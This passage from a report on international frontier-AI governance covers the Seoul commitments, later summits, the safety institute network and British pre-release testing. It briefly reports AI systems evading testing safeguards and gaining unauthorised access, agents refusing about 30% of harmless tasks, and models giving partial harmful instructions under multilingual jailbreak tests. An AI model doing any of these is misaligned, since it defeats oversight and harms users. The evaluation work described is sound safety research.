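Wang and colleagues accept that companies had mostly not promised to publish this information, but consider the test fair because the commitments were public and the companies say they favour transparency. They recommend that future commitments be specific, fit each company's business and allow the public to verify them. The Seoul text was more specific than the earlier commitments, because it called for a named document by a fixed date. It did little about verification, as a dispute over one of Google's models soon showed.

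### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for free. It published nothing about safety testing at the time, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model, because the release was experimental.

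On 9 April 2025, Nolan and Kahn wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had apparently broken promises to the American government and at international summits. Google did not answer their direct questions about whether AISI had tested the model. Fortune reported that Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after releasing the model, and that one AI governance specialist called the card "meager". A Google spokesperson said that any suggestion the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

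On 28 April Google added a note to the card that external testers had taken part, but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June.

On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians of several parties to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they called on Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments. It said its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

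PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of the first commitment by publishing its risk assessment late, and of explicitly violating the eighth by not saying whether governments had taken part. The complaint about lateness has weak support in the text, because the first commitment requires a company to assess risks before deployment but not to publish the assessment by then. Google may have done the tests on time. The signatories also never defined deployment, so Google could argue that an experimental release did not count. But that argument would leave a large gap in the commitments, because a model open to everyone can do the same harm whatever the company calls it.

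The complaint about government involvement is stronger. Google had agreed to explain how governments were involved, "if at all", but it confirmed AISI's part only five months after release, when parliamentarians complained. Its reply did not say when AISI had tested the model or what AISI had found, so the public could not tell whether the tests came before or after 25 March. The commitments set no deadline for the explanation, however, and they do not require outside testing by any particular body, so Google did not have to let Britain test the model.

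Nolan reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. OpenAI had more capable models by then, so its argument fits the Seoul definition. But whether the commitments apply to a model then depends heavily on whether its developer considers it a frontier model.

### Weaker promises to stop

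A company can publish its framework on time and later change its commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without crossing a clear limit that would make anyone stop. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions of Anthropic's policy.

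According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and some companies now say a pause would depend on what competitors do. Axios pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' grades may therefore be harsh, but changes to published policies are publicly documented.

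The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model above the thresholds makes no exception for what rivals do. On a plain reading, a company that would go ahead with such a model because a competitor had done so is no longer keeping the promise. But the companies also wrote that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve, and that they would give their reasons in public. Those paragraphs include this promise, the strongest commitment made at Seoul, so a company could argue that it may withdraw even this one as long as it explains why.

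### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the British announcement but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). The government elected in July 2024 promised a law on the most powerful models but had not passed one when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

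California's Senate Bill 53, the first such state law in the United States, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it applies when a model passes a threshold. Fines can reach $1 million. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

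Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that calls for a "safety and security framework". A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* described this as the companies' existing frameworks under another name. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these legal duties on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

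The Seoul commitments to assess risks, set thresholds and plan safeguards now have close legal counterparts, as does the commitment to publish in California. The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model has no close legal counterpart. California can enforce such a promise if a company includes it in its framework, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the law does not require companies to include it. This may encourage companies to promise less, because they can now be fined for breaking a published promise. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, although it cited competition, not the law, as its reason.

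The summit deserves only part of the credit for these laws. Zhang and colleagues write that the companies' frameworks informed legislation in the EU, California and New York, but companies had begun publishing them in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Anthropic and OpenAI both had one before the summit. The EU was also already negotiating its AI Act when the Bletchley Park summit took place.

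The Seoul summit added a common description of a safety framework, a deadline, and signatures from companies that had not yet written a framework. This probably made it easier to pass laws requiring frameworks, because most of the companies had already promised them, but this is an inference from the order of events. The laws seem to have improved the frameworks more than the summit did. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European legal deadlines approached, more than a year after the Paris deadline.

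## Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026 and the meetings since: how the agenda changed

At Seoul the companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Although Paris was the obvious place to compare them, the French hosts called the event the AI Action Summit and gave most of it to investment, work, energy and the wider use of AI. India moved the agenda further toward these subjects in New Delhi a year later. Leaders returned to the control of frontier models only in autumn 2026, and mostly outside the summit series.

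### The Paris statement

Governments set out six priorities in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025): make AI more widely available; keep it open, inclusive and safe; encourage innovation without letting a few companies dominate the market; shape its effects on work; make it environmentally sustainable; and coordinate how countries govern it.

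Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, founded a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to help public projects with data, computing power, money and audits. The governments also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, set up with the International Energy Agency, and called for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

One of the statement's six paragraphs deals with safety. The signatories commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the "voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity", such as false and misleading content. They did not mention frontier models, cyberattacks, biological weapons, testing before release or governments' access to models. The New Zealand computer scientist Ali Knott pointed out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that they also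 left out the scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park.

According to Transformer's *Leaked*, a draft from 30 January, twelve days before the summit closed, already "barely mentions AI risks", so these omissions were not a last-minute concession to win signatures. Experts told the newsletter that the draft was a "wasted opportunity".

China signed the Paris summit statement, although Britain had kept it out of the testing agreement at Bletchley Park. The published list of signatories has 58 country entries but includes Estonia twice, so 57 countries signed on the day. International organisations, universities and campaign groups also signed. The only AI company to sign was Hugging Face, which hosts openly published models.

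### What happened to the Seoul thresholds

Companies at Seoul had agreed to set their own thresholds for severe risks. Ministers had also hoped to prepare proposals before Paris for identifying such thresholds, which could have given governments a common standard. They adopted none in Paris, and their statement does not mention thresholds.

The companies' frameworks received little attention either. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence and security think tank RUSI, describes how participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city. The scientific report was discussed in a back room. In the main programme, French President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion fund for Europe.

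RUSI wrote that the organisers had "not so much deprioritised as excised" the discussion of risk. Delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) as science fiction. RUSI found that speakers had little to say about AI's current harms either, so the French agenda would be hard to defend as a turn from speculative dangers to real ones.

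The governments did not record which companies had met the Seoul deadline. Each company continued to set its own threshold for unacceptable risk, so an outside government that wanted to examine a dangerous model had no agreed threshold to cite.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The United States and Britain gave almost opposite reasons for refusing to sign. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. He was objecting more to the direction of policy than to any duty in the text, since the statement would not have regulated anyone. The signatories wanted to limit market concentration and supported a UN dialogue on governing AI. The Trump administration probably disliked both, since it wanted to put American interests first.

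The British government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Knott groups Britain with critics who favour regulation, such as the physicist Max Tegmark, who said the declaration "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" reached at Bletchley Park on the risks of smarter-than-human AI.

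The Paris statement's text supports Britain's complaint about national security. In a footnote, the signatories limited the statement to civil uses of AI, but they described this as the practice of earlier summits, so the footnote alone does not explain Britain's refusal to sign. The larger change was that they did not mention cybersecurity or biotechnology, which had most concerned governments at Bletchley Park.

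The complaint about clarity is weaker, because the Bletchley Declaration was also general. Sunak's representative had defended this as necessary to bring in both the United States and China.

### The New Delhi Declaration

India organised the fourth summit around seven pillars, which it called chakras. Governments used the declaration of the AI Impact Summit mainly to acknowledge voluntary projects under these headings:

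| Subject | What governments acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on spreading access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI in other regions |
| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | An international network of scientific institutions that use AI |
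| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge about adopting AI |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to developing a workforce for AI |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and a guide to resilient infrastructure |

Under "secure and trusted AI", the governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation". This was the closest they came to the subject of the Bletchley Park summit. The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier".

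The word "access" occurs often, but it refers to people's and countries' ability to use AI. No passage concerns a government examining a company's model, before or after release. A safety institute might find the Trusted AI Commons benchmarks useful, but would still need a company's permission to run them on an unreleased model.

The declaration's roughly 90 supporters included the United States, China and Britain, as well as adversaries such as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. As in Paris, the summit also involved large sums of money, and Fortune reported a "$200 billion boost" from it.

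### What companies promised in New Delhi

The companies made two voluntary commitments of their own. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, the participants included four Indian organisations (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket) and international frontier developers.

Under the first commitment, companies are to draw anonymous, combined findings from data on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. A labour ministry might learn, for example, which occupations use a chatbot most and for which tasks. The findings describe models already in use, so governments get no warning from them about unreleased models.

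The second commitment is to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations", which test how well models work in different languages and local settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first commitment of its kind and credits it to years of research and advocacy, but acknowledges that it is not binding.

This kind of testing can also improve safety. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but fulfil it in a language its developer has tested less. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in November 2026 that models perform far worse in many languages and can be less safe in them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He cited a brief by a UN-backed scientific panel in favour of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. In New Delhi,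 however, the companies took on the testing, which they could do without giving any government access to an unreleased model.

### Two readings of New Delhi

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, saw the New Delhi outcome as generic promises that suit the industry. The text supports her view, because governments endorsed voluntary, industry-led measures and asked companies for nothing that governments could later check.

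Defenders of the New Delhi declaration point to its broad support and above all to the signature of the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian public information portal Vikaspedia, called the result a "broad-based global consensus". *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had signed the Paris statement, praised the declaration for emphasising transparency and data on real-world use, but the declaration mentions neither subject. The usage data comes from the companies' commitments, which suggests that these were the more substantial result.

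The declaration has broad support in large part because it requires little of its signatories. A government that feared over-regulation in Paris could sign the New Delhi text without changing any policy. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because Britain rejected the Paris statement for covering national security too thinly, and the New Delhi declaration covers it no better. Britain's priorities may have changed, or it may have been reluctant to refuse again once the United States was willing to sign.

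The new agenda was, however, arguably more useful than the old one to countries with no frontier developer and no institute able to test advanced models. They could immediately use shared tools, training guides and models that worked better in their own languages. The Bletchley Park testing agreement had offered them little, since Britain negotiated it with only ten other participants. But under the new agenda, the broadest forum of governments working on AI no longer discussed how anyone outside a developer's home government would examine the most dangerous models.

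### Proposals to reform the series

A week before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues warned that the summits could not continue as an improvised series of meetings, in a study published through the AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. Velasco's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, and Henry de Zoete, later the director of AISI.

They credited the early summits' success to an unusual format, a regular schedule and the ability to obtain concrete commitments from governments and companies. To preserve these strengths, they made six recommendations for a more formal structure, based on how other international bodies work. The recommendations cover who hosts, what kind of secretariat supports the host, who takes part, who sets the agenda and how often summits are held. They also warned that the summits would have to compete with many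 other international meetings while relations between governments worsened and the technology changed quickly.

France and India each chose their own summit's theme and could drop unfinished work from the previous summit, as France did with the thresholds. A permanent secretariat could have recorded promises and reported at each summit on who had kept them. The number of governments invited also affects what a summit can cover, because 90 governments are unlikely to agree on intrusive tests with national-security implications. A host could hold a smaller meeting on testing alongside the main summit, as happened at Bletchley Park.

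The summits have also become less frequent. Less than seven months passed between Bletchley Park and Seoul, about nine between Seoul and Paris, and a year between Paris and New Delhi. The next summit will come sixteen months after New Delhi.

Reform would have drawbacks for governments. A host that puts money and political effort into a summit wants to choose its subject, and a formal body would give governments that dislike an agenda more chances to block it.

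### The UN dialogue and the September call

The United Nations meanwhile built a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments at the Paris summit had reaffirmed a commitment to start it, and it first met in July 2026. According to allAfrica, Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, because it would leave at most 82 of the UN's 193 members with earlier experience, and more than 82 countries had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration five months before. He was probably counting a narrower set of meetings. Even so, the dialogue was clearly more inclusive than the early summits.

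At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

On 21 September, von der Leyen and leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries issued a joint appeal, reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They called on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks".

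This goes well beyond the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration, and the Bletchley Park testing statement did not use the word "access" either. The leaders also revived the idea of thresholds. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's capabilities passed a certain level.

But they asked companies to write the testing requirement into their own safety protocols, and did not say that the evaluators should be governments. The countries best placed to act did not sign at first. The original signatories did not include the United States, China, or any of the four governments that had hosted the summits.

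### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron returned to the subject with a meeting of about 50 people at the Élysée Palace, many of them joining by video. The meeting led to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which differs sharply from the statement governments had signed in Paris 21 months earlier. The call covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "loss of control", meaning that people might no longer be able to direct or stop an AI system.

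They agreed to work on common methods for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also backed rapid alerts about serious incidents, and policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", with the further qualification "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording lets a company that already works with AISI continue to do so, but one that has never admitted an outside evaluator can argue that its existing practice is to admit none.

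The signatories also promised to comply, under the oversight of "competent national authorities", with safety standards that those authorities set or recognise. They did not say whether this means the authorities of the developer's home country or those of every country where people use the model. An outside government would want the second reading, while an American company under pressure from Washington would prefer the first. The ambiguity already mattered in practice, because the White House had asked companies that autumn to hold models back from Britain.

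The list of signatories changed over the following days. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. It described the text as open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch copy added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, allAfrica reported.

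Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. She also reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text was weak, and that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. Without the United States and China, the early government signatories were outside governments to most of the world's frontier developers. The exceptions were France, home to Mistral AI, and Canada, home to Cohere.

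In a video message on 23 November, Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the text's principles to gain access to markets. A government that set this condition could bargain with a foreign developer even without power over the laboratory itself, but the signatories had not agreed to set it.

### Guterres's call from Bridgetown

Macron sent his message to a special summit on AI safety that the UN and the Barbadian government co-hosted in Bridgetown. There, Guterres called on UN members to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he urged governments to develop the framework within a year and to share information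 about serious incidents and near misses.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, spoke for countries that buy AI but do not build it. An interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She agreed and said it had to be "a condition of the sale". Such a switch would protect a small country after a model on the market had gone wrong, but it would not show officials beforehand what the model could do.

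The summit's participants also wanted to share the benefits of AI more widely, as in New Delhi. According to Xinhua, they proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips, so that every country had basic computing power, and called for more investment in the Global South. They treated safety and capacity as one problem, since a country without chips or specialists could do little with access to a frontier model.

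Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor and the member states will decide whether the talks happen. His appeal does not oblige states to negotiate, and a framework would need the support of the United States and China to cover most frontier developers.

Companies continued to make voluntary promises in the meantime. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* traced them to a meeting that King Charles III had held in Scotland about two months before. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the text. Google had stayed out of the Paris Call, but its signature on these principles shows that it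 had not turned against voluntary pledges in general.

### Geneva 2027

Switzerland is due to host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It will follow a New Delhi declaration that leaves out frontier models and a Paris Call that concentrates on them but has far fewer signatories. Guterres's one-year target for a UN framework runs until November 2027, so the summit will fall a little past the halfway point, and governments could use it to negotiate parts of the framework. The Paris Call also left open which country's authorities should oversee the testing of a model used worldwide, and the Swiss hosts could take up that question.

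## The network of safety institutes and the international scientific report

The early summits started two projects that have continued between meetings. One is a network of safety institutes that work out how to test AI models and sometimes run tests jointly. The other is the scientific report on AI risks, which Yoshua Bengio chairs.

### How the network began and what it became

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy had signed its founding document, the Seoul Statement of Intent, and were potential members, but in September the US government named Kenya as the last founding member instead. The other nine were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The membership was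 the same in July 2026. Neither China nor India is a member, although India has hosted a summit.

The network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. They agreed on four areas of work, which the U.S. Department of Commerce listed as safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. Access to unreleased models was not one of the four. At the same time, the United States assigned the most sensitive testing, for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, to a new taskforce of its own agencies.

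In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described it as part of a wider trend, as the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

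The network's work changed less than its name, because members had concentrated on measurement since 2024. American officials, however, began to describe their role differently. In 2024 they spoke of global coordination, though they also wanted to avoid a patchwork of rules that could hamper innovation. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, CAISI, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

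The members finished their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the document is meant for external evaluators. It covers how to choose what to measure, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full capabilities, and keep records of a test. Officials in Ottawa or Nairobi can use this advice to test any model they have access to, but it does not help them get that access.

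### A joint test in ten languages

The institutes have run three joint tests. The third had two parts and covered agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

| Joint test | Models | Subject | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts and multilingual ability | United States, Britain and Singapore |
| Second | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore |
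| Third, fraud and data leaks | One closed model and one with published weights | Safety of agents in nine languages | Singapore |
| Third, cybersecurity | Two open-source models | How test settings affect agents' results | Britain |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test. The institutes wanted to know whether a model that behaves safely in English also does so in other languages, and whether another AI model can reliably mark its answers.

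The institutes began with 699 prompts in English. There were 251 jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless, to check that the models did not refuse too readily. The institutes translated the set into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. This produced over 6,000 new prompts.

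Singapore's institute put the prompts to both models, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Staff at the participating institutes then marked the answers, with each institute covering one to three languages. Where a person and the judging model disagreed, the person's mark counted. Australia repeated the Mandarin test and Japan repeated the Japanese one on slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the set-up changed the results.

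Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, though every language stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English result. The models were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against requests to violate intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, they sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. An automatic check that looks for a warning could pass such an answer. Vij and colleagues concluded that the judging model was a promising first filter but that people still had to check the subtler cases.

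These results are weak grounds for ranking languages or models. They come from a single run in each language, and in most languages few people marked the answers. Some translated prompts kept English names, so they mixed two languages. The institutes also withheld which model produced which results, so a buyer could not use the findings to choose between models. The institutes said the method mattered more to them than the scores.

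Both models were already public and had published weights, so the institutes needed no permission from Mistral or Google.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a framework for judging who controls an evaluation, classes Kenya's part in the work as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, which showed gaps of up to 31 percentage points between the two models. But they did not choose the models or define the measures, and there is no record that they had direct access to either model. The label is somewhat harsh, since Vij and colleagues report that the institutes refined the safety definitions together. Singapore, which had the tools, ran the test, and no company's refusal kept Kenya from doing so, since the models' weights were published.

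### Testing agents

Kenya had a larger part in the third test, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks and their simulated tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the closed model passed about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the open model about 14% to 35%. Both did worse than the models in the earlier conversation test, though the two tests used different models and tasks.

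An agent could fail without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed this way. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One made up personal details for a false identity and added that such simulations should be used responsibly.

For the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models the same hacking exercises and changed one setting at a time. Most settings had little effect on the success rate, and the choice of exercises had the largest. One model used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set, yet doubling the allowance hardly helped. An evaluator who sees a model run out of tokens might otherwise conclude that it only needed more, so this result is useful to know before testing a costlier model.

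The tests used public models, with the possible exception of the closed model in the fraud test. Seah and colleagues do not name it, but they cite its developer's description of its language abilities, which suggests that it was already on the market. The United States was not listed as a participant in the second or third test, although the hacking exercises used software that CAISI had written.

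### What the other members have received

There is no public record of the institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, Australia or India testing an American model before its release, though some may have done so confidentially. These institutes are publicly known only to have received shared methods and software, and to have taken part in tests of models they could have obtained anyway.

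South Korea's attempt to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model is the best-documented case of one of these countries seeking more. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 companies and institutions access to find and fix weaknesses. In May the Korean technology site Digital Today reported that Britain's AISI was the only institution outside the United States with access, and that South Korea's science ministry was looking into taking part through its own safety institute. The ministry also asked Anthropic to share information about vulnerabilities, according to Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026).

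*Korea joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing for Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported in early June that South Korea would join the project as part of a wider expansion. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) lists the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics among the organisations that got access. The agency is a public body, but it is not the safety institute. The project's purpose was to defend computer systems, and using Mythos to find holes in Korean software is a different task from examining the model itself for dangers.

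The access lasted less than two weeks. On 12 June Anthropic cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, including the Korean organisations, under an American export-control order. South Korea had the company's consent and a place in the project, but neither protected it from the order. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told Nam that the country should use its strength in chip manufacturing to become a trusted partner, since no advanced model can run without semiconductors.

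Within days of the cut-off, Anthropic (2026) announced on 17 June that it had opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum on AI safety with South Korea's science ministry. Digital Today (2026) reported that, under the memorandum, the company and South Korea's safety institute agreed to cooperate on safety evaluations of models and agents. The memorandum followed a conversation between the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the New Delhi summit in February. The summit therefore helped one outside government towards an arrangement on testing frontier models, although its declaration did not address such testing. An agreement with a company cannot lift an export ban, and it is not publicly known whether the Korean institute has since tested an unreleased model.

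Delegates were still thinking about the episode when the network met in Seoul in July. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reported that they wanted the United States to share relevant information earlier, before taking similar action. The request was modest, since advance notice would give an institute time to finish a test or save its results but would not let it keep the model. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's institute, said the episode had added to worries that tighter American and Chinese controls could reshape access to frontier AI around the world.

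### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the known ways of reducing those risks work. Because it is a review, Bengio's team does not need access to anyone's model. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi.

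More than 100 specialists contributed to the second edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations backed it, and governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts. Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, and the advisers do not have to approve the text line by line, as governments do with the summaries of the UN's climate reports. The report contains no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can more easily support it.

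The International AI Safety Report is limited by the evidence available to its writers. Its second edition acknowledges that developers know things about their own systems that governments and independent researchers do not, and that this makes the risks harder to manage. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may choose measures that turn out to be useless, while those who wait for firm evidence may act too late. Secrecy makes this worse, because some of the evidence that officials are waiting for may already exist inside a company. The report's writers can point out such a gap, but they have no power to obtain the missing results.

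No government is known to have demanded, granted or refused access to a model because of the report. Its closest link to a law is indirect. An expert group convened by California's governor drew on the first edition in 2025, and state legislators cited the group's work in Senate Bill 53, California's law on safety frameworks. The group also used many other sources, so the report probably had little influence on the law. Governments have made little use of the report at the summits it was meant to inform. They left the first edition, published only two weeks earlier, out of the Paris statement.

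## Britain's AI Security Institute: voluntary testing in practice

Unlike most institutes in the network, Britain's AISI has a public record of testing American companies' models before release. The testing began in early 2024, and the companies were free to refuse it. This record is the fullest evidence of what an outside government can learn and change through voluntary access.

### A tester without legal powers

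Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that only legislation could give AISI the power to make a company hand over a model. As a recent example of AISI's dependence on goodwill, they cite the 17 days in autumn 2026 when it lost its early access after the White House asked companies to hold new models back.

AISI has not asked for stronger powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to contribute its expertise to common standards. This fits the original plan. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers argued that governments needed to understand AI better before they could regulate it effectively, and gave the institute the job of collecting the evidence.

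Companies have their own reasons to cooperate with AISI. Its staff look for flaws that the company can then fix, and they can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons and hostile states. A favourable result is also more credible when the tester has no stake in the model's launch.

Britain has made its testing agreements one at a time. In April 2024 it agreed with the United States to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the list of posts on AISI's *Blog*. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary agreement with AISI and another with its American counterpart. Google DeepMind signed a new research memorandum with AISI in December 2025. Microsoft's agreement, made in May 2026, covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. AISI has announced no similar agreement with Meta or xAI on its blog, though either company may have a private one.

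### From receiving a model to reporting the results

AISI set out its procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024. Staff choose models they expect to match or beat the best existing ones, and they can estimate this from the computing power used to train them.

Staff do most of the work before the model arrives. They write the tests, have them reviewed, and draft the report, including the kinds of conclusion they expect to reach. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, saves time once the model is available and makes it harder for testers to pick a method because they like its result.

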